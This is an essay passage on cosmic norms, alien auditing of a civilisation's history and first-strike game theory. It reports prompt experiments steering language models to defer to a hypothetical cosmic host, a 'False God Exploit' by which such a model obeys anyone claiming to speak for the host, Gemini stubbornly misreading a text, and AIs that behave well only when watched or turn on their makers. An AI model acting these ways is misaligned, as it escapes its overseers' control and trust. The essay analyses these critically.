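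How much reflection achieves will depend on how good the AIs are at philosophy. One commenter on *AI 2040* asked why, if superintelligences could work out what torture and slavery are, people would not have them solve the rest of moral philosophy before dividing up the universe. A co-author largely agreed that people should, but said that making AIs this good at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default. Without such AIs, people could wait a thousand years and still choose the wrong rules.

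## Whether older civilisations have norms that newcomers must meet

Other civilisations may already have rules for space. Bostrom's draft paper *AI creation and the cosmic host* argues that far more powerful beings probably exist, that they may share norms, and that any superintelligence we build should respect those norms. The paper doesn't mention the Great Filter, but Ford treats judgement by others as part of a later filter.

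### Why a cosmic host might exist

Bostrom uses "cosmos" to mean everything that exists, including any other universes, so the cosmic host could include beings who can never reach us. There are several independent reasons to expect a host of some kind.

| Possible host | Why it might exist | Whether it could act on us |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations elsewhere in our universe | An infinite universe would contain infinitely many, and a merely enormous one would probably contain some | Only if they are close enough |
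| Civilisations in other universes | Some theories of the early universe predict a vast number of universes, and string theory seems to allow them | No |
| Simulators | If we live in a simulation, someone is running it | Yes |
| A god or gods | Some religions hold that they exist | Yes |
| Superintelligences that we create | We may build them soon | Yes, once they exist |

Bostrom thinks it is far from certain, and arguably unlikely, that the observable universe contains anyone else. Much of the scientific case for a host therefore concerns civilisations too far away to stop a newcomer from doing anything. Simulators and gods could stop us, but the evidence for them is much more disputed.

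Even a host with complete power over us might choose not to use it. Bostrom imagines parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could inject the child with a serum that guaranteed this. They might decide not to, out of respect for the child's autonomy, and still hope that the child chooses the farm. A simulator might also leave us alone because interference would defeat the purpose of the simulation.

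### How its members could come to share norms

The members of a host might end up wanting the same things. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves might converge on one set of values, as some moral realists expect. Bostrom also raises the possibility that nearly all civilisations make the same mistake in aligning their AI, so that the resulting AIs share a goal none of their makers intended.

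Civilisations with different values could still agree on rules. Those in contact could develop rules as countries do, and those out of contact might predict one another's choices and adjust their own to match. Even enemies might support a common rule, just as two countries at war might both want a stronger power to make them stop.

Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that our behaviour may affect how the host treats us or the things we care about. The moral reasons depend on what morality is. If moral truths consist partly of cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, then breaking the norms may be wrong in itself. If moral truths are independent of what anyone wants, the host probably knows them better than we do, because its members surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge.

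Norms with no special authority might also deserve respect. Bostrom gives the example of someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with other passengers who all want the window open. That person may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if they are strong enough to get their way. He also mentions house guests and new immigrants, who may have reason to follow rules they had no part in making.

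These comparisons have limits. The passenger, the guest and the immigrant chose to enter a shared place, and they know what the others there want. We did not choose to join the cosmos, and no host has told us its wishes. The examples also involve mild demands, such as obeying a slightly harmful law, so they give us no reason to obey a host that wanted something cruel.

### A good cosmic citizen

Bostrom thinks people who create a superintelligence have both moral and selfish reasons to make it a good cosmic citizen, just as parents usually have both kinds of reason to raise their children as good citizens. Such a superintelligence would cooperate widely, contribute to others' welfare and try to calm conflicts between members of the host. It could probably keep some resources for its own purposes.

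A newcomer might also have a say in what the norms should be, but would not decide how much. Votes could be allocated by person, by civilisation, by available energy or by seniority. Bostrom thinks we should not insist on whichever system seems fairest to us if the existing order uses another.

A newcomer that wanted only modest resources would be easier to live with. Bostrom points out that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A civilisation that thought value grew in proportion to resources would be indifferent between the two, and would want every galaxy it could reach. Pursuing the best feasible future, as MacAskill describes it, could therefore make humanity a worse neighbour unless humanity also learned to compromise.

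The host might prefer that we build superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out the norms and acting on them. Bostrom infers that the host would dislike delays that greatly increased the risk of our never building one. A company with a year's lead could pause for six months to check its safety measures without adding much to that risk, since its competitors would soon catch up. A six-month global ban might add more, because support for it could grow and its enforcement agencies could become stronger. But a host that expected our superintelligence to be hostile would presumably welcome the delay.

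### Five assumptions

Bostrom's argument relies on five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilisations are rational enough for us to reason about their behaviour.
2. At least some of them can coordinate over enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens in places they do not control.
4. Those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to comply.
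5. A superintelligence could find out what the preferences are.

If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Nobody knows the right figures, but even someone confident that a host exists should be less confident that we can follow its norms.

Rationality looks like the safest of the five, because the argument concerns only civilisations that have built very advanced technology, and those must be good at planning. This holds even though alien minds may be very unlike ours and human intelligence may be an accident of our history. Octopuses, for example, are clever and can handle objects but have not developed advanced technology, so the argument does not cover species like them. Advanced civilisations could still disagree about what rational planning recommends.

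Coordination is harder. Because messages between stars are so slow, any norms shared across a galaxy would probably be simple and rarely change.

Many advanced civilisations may not care what strangers do. They might think interference is wrong, or have lost interest in the outside world. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2018 that some might hibernate for billions of years, until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. A host needs only some civilisations that care, but if they are a small minority, it is unclear why their wishes should count for more than everyone else's. Civilisations that were hibernating when the rules were made might also object to them later.

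Bostrom acknowledges that, without a message from the host, our own thinking about morality may be our only guide to its norms. A superintelligence would think better than we do, but it would still need telescopes to find out whether there is anyone within a billion light years.

The best guesses at older civilisations' norms are rules that would suit almost anyone, such as avoiding extreme cruelty, cooperating where both sides gain and being slow to do anything irreversible. A mature civilisation would probably follow these rules anyway, so the norms would add little guidance. They would matter more if they included something we would not have thought of, but we would be unlikely to guess that.

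### Contact and influence

Civilisations that met repeatedly could develop norms much as countries on Earth have. But they might meet only at their borders, where they could see little of what happened farther in. They could check whether a neighbour was massing weapons at the border far more easily than whether it was torturing digital minds a thousand light years inside its territory. Norms formed this way might therefore cover aggression between civilisations but leave out most cruelty within them.

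Norms between civilisations also depend on a rough balance of power. A civilisation that could easily crush its neighbours would have little need to agree norms with them. But if defenders have a strong advantage in space, an established civilisation could ignore its neighbours' demands, and any norm would last only while everyone gained from it.

A powerful civilisation might need fewer resources to influence others than to rule them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union shaped the policies of many countries without annexing them. Long communication delays would make repeated bargaining impractical, so a civilisation might instead announce a lasting policy, such as trading only with those who followed certain rules. This approach would fail if the civilisation couldn't make its promises credible, or if conquest took fewer resources.

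Bostrom describes how the host could influence us without contact. It could predict how we would behave and act accordingly in its own territory, for instance by creating more lives of a kind we value if it expected us to respect its wishes. That gives us a reason to comply only if we care about lives we will never see and know enough about the host to expect the bargain. The host would also have to predict the choices of a civilisation it may never have observed.

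### Cooperation between strangers who never meet

Civilisations might cooperate without predicting one another in detail, because they reason in similar ways. Oesterheld (2017) developed this idea, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) uses the example of a game between you and an exact copy of yourself. Each of you must press one of two buttons without seeing what the other does. The "keep" button gives you $1, and the "give" button gives the other player $2. You care only about your own money, and the two of you will never meet again.

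| | Your copy gives | Your copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $2 each | You get nothing, your copy gets $3 |
| You keep | You get $3, your copy gets nothing | $1 each |

Whatever your copy does, you get $1 more by keeping. Under causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice would cause, you should therefore keep. But an exact copy will reason as you do and press the same button, so you will each get $2 if you give and $1 if you keep. Under evidential decision theory, which takes into account what your choice indicates about your copy's choice, you should give. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

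The argument weakens as the players become less alike. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability q, giving earns you 2q on average and keeping earns 1 + 2(1 − q), so giving is better only if q is above 75%. An identical twin might match your choice that often, but an alien probably would not.

In a large enough universe, the number of players could make up for weak similarity between them. Chi and Aldred imagine a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values and the other 990,000 want things you neither like nor dislike. Each agent can either spend $1 on its own values or produce $3 and divide it equally among all the agents' values. Suppose that when you choose an option, each agent who shares your values becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose it too, and each of the others becomes 0.1 points more likely. Your values then receive about $21 if you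 spend only on them and about $30 if you share.

Almost all of the $30 comes from agents with other values. If you had half as much influence over everyone, the totals would be about $11 and $15, so sharing would still be better. But if your influence over agents with different values fell below about 0.07 points, while your influence over those who share your values stayed at 0.2, sharing would be worse. Sharing is therefore better only if your choice is strong enough evidence of what agents with different values will do. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, another posting of the explainer, calls the ratio between these two influences "highly contested".

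The agents you help do not have to be the ones who help you. In another of Chi and Aldred's examples, A can only help B, B can only help C, and C can only help A. They get $1, $1 and $2 if they all do nothing, and $7, $4 and $5 if they all help. Each has a reason to help if it expects the others to reason the same way.

A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* objected that its argument assumes we care about events we can never causally affect. One of its authors agreed that the argument would matter much less to anyone who didn't care about such events.

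Gains also shrink quickly if most other agents are likely to share your values already, because there is less to trade. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, analyses two types of agent that start with equal resources and can divide them between both types' goals. Suppose that the value produced grows with the square root of the resources used, and that each agent thinks any other agent has a probability p of being the other type. If both types follow the best symmetrical deal, each gains

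√(1 + (p/(1 − p))²) − 1

as a share of what it would have had without the deal.

| Chance that another agent is the other type (p) | Share of resources each gives to the other type's goals | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

When p is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. The gain falls more slowly if extra resources lose value faster, as in a version of the model that uses logarithms.

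The agents also have to settle on the same deal without talking. Treutlein shows that they must all give the same weights to one another's goals to reach an outcome in which nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. Choosing those weights is Bostrom's question of how to count votes, except that the agents can't discuss it.

A deal among everyone may not be stable either. In some cases a smaller group could do better by making its own deal, and cooperation between two agents can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. There might then be several groups with incompatible norms instead of one set shared by all.

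Nobody punishes a civilisation for ignoring all this. It would have less reason to expect cooperation from others like it, but the loss would occur in places it could never visit, so a civilisation that cared only about its own region would lose nothing.

### Experiments with language models

Bostrom wants us to build a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms. Experiments from early 2026, described in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, tested whether written instructions could push today's language models in that direction. (ECL is short for evidential cooperation in large worlds, and ASI for artificial superintelligence.) They worked as follows:

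1. The author began with 37 rules based on an early "constitution" that Anthropic had published for its models.
2. Six simulated delegates proposed changes to each rule. Five represented schools of ethics, such as Kantian and Buddhist thought, and the sixth represented the cosmic host.
3. A language model combined the changes into a single constitution. One version assumed a 10% chance that the host and its norms exist, and another assumed 90%.
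4. Other models read one of these constitutions, or none, and then responded to 30 moral dilemmas. In each, they chose whether to put human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's wishes first.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7%. The 90% constitution affected some models much more than others.

| Model | Change in how often it put the host first |
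|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 percentage points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 points |

The change for Opus 4.6 is roughly one dilemma, since each of the 30 dilemmas is worth about 3.3 points. Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but mostly towards reducing suffering. GPT-5.1 put the host first less often than before. Gemini 3 Pro became 15 points less likely to put the host first under the 10% constitution, so it seems to have responded to the stated probability.

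The author also wrote a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only abstract advice about choosing policies that similar agents could all follow. Its effect on Gemini 3 Pro was even larger, at 25 points, which suggests that the model was responding to more than science-fiction vocabulary. But this version also dropped a rule that prioritised preventing severe suffering. That rule had turned several models against the host in a dilemma involving trillions of suffering simulated beings, so its absence might explain part of the difference.

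A separate set of questions tested whether models preferred evidential or causal reasoning. After the models read the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of evidential answers rose by 29 points and Opus 4.5's rose by 12. Opus 4.5 therefore became more open to the reasoning behind cosmic cooperation, but not much more willing to put the host first.

Gemini also may not have been reasoning carefully. In two group discussions about the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the document expressed far more confidence in the host than it did. The other models corrected Gemini by quoting the text, but in one discussion it never accepted the correction and accused them of hallucinating.

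Most results come from only three runs, and AI wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions. The author did not test a scrambled constitution of the same length, which would have helped show whether the models were following the logic of the original. The project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists further work on strategic games and on the internal workings of a smaller model.

These results are only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. A few pages in a prompt influence a model much less than training does, and the results changed noticeably between one version of Gemini and the next. The models were also told which option the host would prefer. A superintelligence would have to work that out for itself, and then decide whether to comply when it had the power to refuse.

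### When a norm is only a demand

People follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it too. A rule that holds only because one party could easily destroy anyone who broke it is domination. We would still have a prudential reason to obey, but most of Bostrom's moral reasons would no longer apply, because strength does not make a tyrant's wishes right and winning a war is poor evidence of moral insight.

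Obedience might not even be prudent if the host's members work against one another, as Bostrom allows, because pleasing one could offend another. The right response also depends on who those members are. In a recorded conversation from the language-model project, Claude Opus 4.1 argued that deferring to simulators is quite different from deferring to powerful aliens. We would defer to aliens mainly to protect ourselves, whereas learning that we were simulated might force us to rethink what our own values meant.

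Deference could also be dangerous when no host is present. An AI trained to obey cosmic norms might obey anyone who convincingly claimed to speak for the host, a weakness that Gemini called the "False God Exploit". People could similarly overrule objections to their plans by invoking a host that nobody can consult.

Bostrom suggests a more cautious form of humility, which is to keep some resources uncommitted until we hear from the host or come closer to understanding morality as well as it does. We could set aside only a small share of the galaxies within reach and use the rest as we thought best. But he warns that the host might care what we do before then and whether our successors will be willing to listen.

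## Whether past misconduct would be discovered and punished

Even if no cosmic host exists, a newcomer might one day have to answer to other civilisations. In "Transparency of History in Galactic Game Theory" and "Cosmic Auditability as Alignment Pressure", Adam Ford argues that these civilisations would find out how the newcomer had behaved before they met it, and would shut it out if it had behaved badly. A civilisation that expected this would have a selfish reason to behave well from the start.

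### Ford's argument

Ford relies on four premises:

1. Advanced civilisations can recover one another's histories.
2. They can read one another's minds.
3. Cooperators outnumber defectors.
4. No first strike is decisive, so a defector cannot escape judgement by destroying its judges.

Ford concludes that a bad record would bring exclusion. This would deter misconduct only if the cooperators were also willing to exclude a defector, and if the defector would lose more from exclusion than it gained from the misconduct. Some of these assumptions concern physics, and others are closer to hopes about what strangers will be like.

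| Assumption | Physics or hope |
|---|---|
| Conduct leaves traces that last until contact | Physics, but true only of some conduct |
| Others can reconstruct a history from the traces | Partly physics, partly hope about future technology |
| Others can read a newcomer's mind | Mostly hope, though a newcomer could choose to let them |
| No first strike is decisive | Partly physics, since distance seems to help prepared defenders |
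| Cooperators outnumber defectors | Hope |
| Cooperators will exclude a defector | Hope |
| Exclusion costs more than misconduct gains | Hope, and it depends on how long contact takes |

One important point in Ford's favour is that nobody can recall light that has already left their planet, because nothing can overtake it. Observers 1,000 light years away see Earth as it was 1,000 years ago, and if they travelled towards us, they could watch the centuries since then speeded up.

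The forum post *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* applies similar reasoning to AI. The best evidence that a civilisation is trustworthy is a long record of coexistence between its machines and their makers, which nobody can produce quickly. An AI that killed or enslaved its makers would have to start that record again from nothing. The post acknowledges that this argument would not influence an AI that pursued an arbitrary goal and gave no weight to its own survival. But most AIs with arbitrary goals would need to survive to achieve them, so the argument may apply more widely than the post suggests.

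### The long first turn

Ford recognises a serious difficulty, the "long first turn", in which a newcomer may exploit others for ages before it meets anyone able to object. Its victims could be digital minds, weaker settlements or a less advanced species.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Exploitation gains g a year until contact at time T. With probability q, others then discover the misconduct and impose a punishment that costs c a year for H years. If the civilisation cares equally about all times, exploitation pays when gT is greater than qcH, or

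q < gT/(cH)

Suppose g equals c, contact comes after a million years and the punishment lasts for a billion. Exploitation is then worthwhile only if q, the chance of punishment, is below 0.1%. An audit could therefore be very unreliable and still deter exploitation. Even if it had to succeed at five steps, each with a 50% chance, q would be about 3%, or thirty times the threshold.

But a million years may be far too short. In *The Long Term Future of History*, Hanson estimates that aggressive civilisations with independent origins are on average 1 to 4 billion light years apart. If two of them set out at the same time and expanded towards each other at nearly light speed, they would meet after 0.5 to 2 billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If contact comes after a billion years and punishment then lasts a billion years, a civilisation gains more from exploitation than it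 loses, unless punishment is certain.

The punishment could last longer. If neighbours kept it up until the expansion of the universe separated them, which Hanson expects in about 150 billion years, the threshold would fall to about 0.7%. All these times are uncertain. Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate when we would meet such civilisations from three parameters, each known only to within about a factor of four.

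Patience matters even more than the date of contact. If the civilisation discounts the future at a rate r a year and the punishment never ends, the gains are worth g(1 − e^(−rT))/r today and the expected punishment costs qce^(−rT)/r. Exploitation pays if

q < (g/c)(e^(rT) − 1)

The table gives this threshold when g equals c.

| Discount rate per year | Contact after a million years | Contact after a billion years |
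|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | Always pays |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10.5% | Always pays |
| 10⁻⁶ | Always pays | Always pays |

A discount rate of 10⁻⁶ a year is extremely low by human standards, since it makes a benefit in a hundred years worth 99.99% of the same benefit today. Yet even at this rate, a million-year wait removes the deterrent completely. At 1% a year, exploitation yields a net gain whenever contact is more than 69 years away.

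Even a patient civilisation has reason to discount future punishment, because it may not survive to face it. If it has a one in a million chance of destroying itself each year, it should discount at about that rate. Ford's threat therefore works best on civilisations that are secure and care about their distant future. Many of these would probably behave well anyway, but an immortal dictator with an unshakeable regime would also have reason to fear punishment.

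The model also assumes that everyone knows when contact will come. If it could come in any year with probability λ, exploitation pays if

q < (g/c)(r/λ)

If g equals c, the yearly chance of contact is one in a million and the discount rate is 10⁻⁹, the threshold probability of punishment is again 0.1%. If the discount rate is as high as the chance of contact, exploitation is worthwhile unless punishment is certain.

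A newcomer might also be wrong to think it is alone. Korhonen (2013) points out in *MAD with aliens?* that a hostile civilisation a billion years old would have had time to place automated sentinels around most stars. A civilisation that wanted to audit newcomers could have done the same, and its sentinels would then have observed the whole first turn. But nobody has found any sign of such sentinels, so a newcomer would have to decide how much weight to give the possibility that they exist.

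### How much evidence would last

Signals weaken with distance. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away today's best instruments could detect a planet whose technology matched ours.

| Source of radio signals | Greatest distance at which we could detect it |
|---|---|
| Radar aimed at planets and asteroids | 12,000 light years |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light years |
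| Mobile phone networks | 4 light years |
| The transmitter on a Voyager probe | 0.97 light years |

An older civilisation could detect the phone networks from 4,000 light years away using dishes with a million times the area, because detection distance grows with the square root of a receiver's sensitivity. The dishes would cover about 33,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium, and a civilisation that can cross the Galaxy would have little difficulty building them.

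However, detecting a phone network is much easier than following the conversations on it, and the strongest signals are not the most revealing. An auditor who detected our asteroid radar would learn that we exist and own a large dish, but nothing about how we treat farmed chickens. A civilisation that expanded with small, quiet probes would reveal even less.

Visitors could look for physical traces instead. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether we could tell if an industrial civilisation had lived on Earth many millions of years ago. They found that our own civilisation will leave a clear mark in the rocks, but that it will resemble the marks of some natural events in many respects. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), all our pollution would fit within a centimetre of sediment, and anyone searching would be unlikely to find artefacts more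 than about 4 million years old.

Some evidence might survive on the surface for a million years, but probably not for a billion. Places without weather or moving continents should preserve it for longer. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to search images of the Moon for alien artefacts. But even the well-preserved ruins of a factory might not show whether its workers were free.

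Crimes against digital minds could be even harder to uncover, because their owners could erase both the victims and the records. Ford's premise about reading minds would help, since auditors could find evidence in the memories of culprits who remembered their crimes, rather than in ruins. But auditors would need access to those minds, and a civilisation could edit its memories or replace the members who knew. Gaps in its archives would look suspicious, although after a billion years an innocent civilisation would probably have gaps too.

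### Forged histories

A civilisation might also offer a false history. Hanson expects distant civilisations to be intensely curious about one another and to exchange information by light and by physical emissaries. Light is fast and hard for intermediaries to tamper with, but carries relatively little data. Emissaries can carry far more, but recipients will find it harder to trust that the data is unaltered, particularly if it has passed through several civilisations.

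Hanson suggests combining light signals with archives carried by emissaries. A civilisation could use light to send a cryptographic hash of its archives, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. When an emissary arrived with the full archives much later, the recipients could check them against the hash. A civilisation could also check its own history against signals it had sent long before, if others had reflected them back.

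This would work only if nobody could break the hash scheme over billions of years, including civilisations that wanted to change the record. Even then, it would prove only that the archives hadn't changed since the code was sent, not that they were accurate to begin with. A civilisation could write a flattering false history, send out its code immediately, and have that history pass the check a billion years later. The lie would be harder to maintain if independent witnesses had kept their own records.

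One of Hanson's readers argued that if a neighbour offers to sell you the early history of a third civilisation, you should pay no more than it would have cost to fake the data convincingly, which might be less than the cost of transporting the real data. The same reasoning applies to an audit, because evidence is less convincing when it is cheap to forge. Even a very expensive forgery could be worthwhile for an exploiter facing a billion years of exclusion.

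Another reader proposed sending the blueprint for a computer, followed by a program to run on it. The same reader had written separately about the catastrophic risks of finding alien AI this way. Auditors who knew of these risks might refuse to open a newcomer's archives.

Rivals could also forge evidence against the innocent, which would weaken the deterrent even if every exploiter were likely to be punished. The deterrent depends on the difference between the guilty's and the innocent's chances of punishment. In the example with a threshold of 0.1%, exploitation would be worthwhile if the guilty had a 3% chance of punishment and the innocent a 2.95% chance.

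### Whether anyone would punish

Even if an audit uncovers past misconduct, someone still has to punish it, and each civilisation may prefer to leave that to others, as Forethought expects settlements to do. Having more cooperators can make this problem worse, so Ford's premise that cooperators outnumber defectors may not solve it.

Game theorists call the problem the volunteer's dilemma. Stopping an exploiter benefits every cooperator, but only those who act take a loss. If that loss is half the benefit, and each cooperator acts with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, then with two cooperators the chance that at least one acts is 75%. As the number of cooperators grows, this chance falls towards 50%. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes how Navarro and Pereau recently applied the dilemma to strikes between civilisations.

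Exclusion is easier to organise than war because each civilisation only has to refuse to deal with the offender, which also protects it from being cheated. But a punishment this easy to impose may do the offender little harm. According to a summary of a talk by Sandberg, *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, civilisations would be unlikely to bargain over raw materials, because shipping them so far would cancel the gains. They would probably trade information or services instead.

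A technologically mature civilisation might lose little by being excluded from such trade. If it lost a thousandth as much each year from exclusion as it had gained from exploitation, then in the example with contact after a million years, exploitation would leave it better off unless punishment was certain. If exclusion did do serious harm, the outcast would offer generous terms to any trading partner, which would tempt some cooperators to trade with it.

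Stronger punishments would be hard to inflict, because the defensive advantage behind Ford's fourth premise would protect exploiters too.

### When fear leads to a first strike

Even a civilisation with a spotless record might be in danger if others feared it. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that contact could lead to a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks only because it fears that the other will. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared context. Two civilisations that only exchanged signals would have no such context, so neither could reliably reassure the other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk and that even knowing another civilisation's location could be dangerous.

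An invented example shows how little fear it might take. The numbers are your payoffs, and your neighbour's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Your neighbour waits | Your neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 100 | 0 |
| You strike | 99 | 50 |

You and your neighbour do best if you both wait. But if you think your neighbour is more than about 2% likely to strike, striking first is the better choice. Your neighbour can work this out too, so it has reason to fear you, which makes your own fear more reasonable.

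The ability to travel between stars could alone be enough to provoke a pre-emptive attack. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne probe at half the speed of light would carry the energy of about 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, roughly half that of the world's nuclear arsenals. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel travelling so close to light speed that any signals from it would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the vessel. Such short warning would give other civilisations a strong motive to hide, or to destroy possible enemies first.

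The dark forest idea, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, takes this reasoning to its limit. It holds that any civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once, so every sensible civilisation stays silent. An audit would achieve nothing in such a galaxy, because cooperators could not safely share what they knew about an offender, and a good record would not protect a civilisation from neighbours who feared its future behaviour.

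*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates civilisations that grow in power at different rates and can attack, hide or do nothing. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilisations that preferred not to harm others sometimes attacked a growing neighbour if they were unsure of its intentions. But the simulation assumes that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target completely, whereas Ford denies that any first strike is decisive. It therefore shows what could happen if Ford is wrong about first strikes, but it isn't evidence that Ford is wrong.

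Korhonen gives the best reasons to think Ford is right. An attacker has to find every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate and escape punishment by anyone else. An attacker who is 95% sure of each still has an 18.5% chance of being attacked in return, and at 90% the chance is 34%. These confidence levels are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the four conditions are independent. In the invented game, though, if striking a peaceful neighbour carries an 18.5% chance of losing everything, the level of fear needed to justify a strike rises from 2% to about 28%.

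The attackers' information would also be out of date. Korhonen estimates that a million civilisations spread evenly across the Galaxy would be about 200 light years apart on average, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the light that prompted it left the target. By then the target might have distant habitats or colonies. Korhonen says that 5,000 survivors growing at 1% a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would take about 1,400, but that is still a short respite for an attacker who wanted lasting safety.

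An advanced civilisation might also build decoys that look like a primitive civilisation and wait to see who attacks. The risk of decoys could restrain even a newcomer in its long first turn, since it could not be sure that its first targets were as helpless as they seemed.

Korhonen draws on the Cold War, when a study group that briefed President Eisenhower in 1954 proposed provoking war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The United States never did this, partly because no attack could reliably prevent retaliation. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because the two sides could talk to each other.

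Jebari and Asker (2024) offer another reason for hope in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. If we found one civilisation nearby, we should expect many more that we had not seen, and something must have kept them from attacking us. If each side assumed the other was unlikely to attack, both would avoid the trap. This fits Ford's picture of a peaceful majority. But distance, ignorance or lack of interest could also have kept us safe, and none of these would make anyone punish misconduct.

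Unseen witnesses complicate all these arguments. Dam examined sixteen treatments of first strikes, and ten of them assume that everyone involved is known. In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation faces a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. If nobody else acts, the civilisation can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods if it strikes, and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice, whatever else the civilisation believes, only if it thinks the chance that an unseen party will act is at most 44.5%. With two hundred further periods, that limit falls to about 4%.

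So anyone who argues for striking first has to show that interference from others is unlikely. Dam proves that the limit is below one half for every course of action, so anyone who argues for cooperation has to show the same, because an unseen party might reward a strike and punish restraint. Ford's premise that most strangers are cooperators would rule this out in most cases, but it is one of the premises with the least support from physics.

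### Good conduct adopted from fear

A civilisation that behaved well only because it expected others to discover and punish misconduct would have some of the abilities that maturity requires. It would have to restrain its members for millions of years and take very distant consequences seriously. But it might not have chosen good aims. If it learned that nobody else was within reach, or that the evidence had decayed, it would lose its reason to behave well.

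Its conduct would also depend on what the auditors cared about. It could go on mistreating digital minds if the auditors were indifferent to them, and it would turn away refugees from a neighbouring tyranny if the auditors disliked outsiders who sheltered them. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom compares disregard for cosmic norms to the selfishness of someone who pursues only their own interest. Obeying the norms only to avoid punishment would be more prudent, but it would also be selfish.

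For potential victims, restraint out of fear would still be much better than no restraint. Human laws work partly through fear, and many people who first obeyed a law to avoid punishment have come to think that breaking it would be wrong. A civilisation that built its institutions around fair treatment out of fear might similarly keep them after it had forgotten the original reason.

If Ford is right that advanced civilisations can read minds, auditors could tell a trustworthy civilisation from one that behaves well only out of fear. They might exclude civilisations that would misbehave once unwatched, as well as those that already had. The safest course for a newcomer would then be to become trustworthy, perhaps by creating successors who valued fair dealing for its own sake. Those successors would be mature even if their makers had acted out of fear. But the makers would have to create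 them early in the long first turn, when they had the most to gain from exploitation and the least evidence that anyone would ever check.

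## Whether a later failure could explain the silent sky

A later failure helps to explain the silence only if it stops nearly every civilisation before its expansion becomes visible. Most of the failures described so far come after that point or do not stop expansion.

| Way to fail | When it would usually act | Could it help explain the silence? |
|---|---|---|
| One of many settlements starts a disaster that spreads | After the civilisation has settled thousands of systems | Only if the disaster also removes the witnesses |
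| A race for resources | During expansion | No, because racers are easy to see |
| Drifting values | Over many generations of settlement | No |
| Permanent tyranny | At any time | Only if it keeps everyone at home |
| Mistreatment of digital minds | At any time | No, because cruelty does not prevent expansion |
| Exclusion by other civilisations | After contact | No, because an outcast can still expand |
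| Destruction by other civilisations | Before expansion, if they keep watch nearby | Only if the attackers stay hidden too |

A civilisation that expanded and then collapsed might escape notice if nobody was looking at the right time. This is unlikely in our own galaxy, because settlers would probably have reached Earth before the collapse and interfered with the evolution of life here. Other galaxies are harder to judge. Suppose every galaxy once held a civilisation that used nearly all its starlight for a million years and then vanished. Over ten billion years, the chance of catching any given one would be one in ten thousand, so a survey of 100,000 galaxies should find about ten. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of that size, which found no galaxy where anyone was using more than 85% of the starlight. Collapse could therefore hide these civilisations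 only if they were rarer or shorter-lived than this.

### Disasters that come too late

The journalist George Dvorsky listed twelve ways humanity could destroy the solar system. According to a footnote in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Anders Sandberg considered whether any of them might be the Great Filter and concluded that they were poor candidates, because most need technology far beyond interstellar travel, such as the ability to re-engineer a star. A civilisation would probably have settled other stars before it could carry them out.

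The same reasoning counts against some ways of triggering vacuum decay as explanations for the silent sky. If the trigger is a black hole made with a galaxy-sized accelerator, the civilisation will have rebuilt much of its galaxy first, and others could see that.

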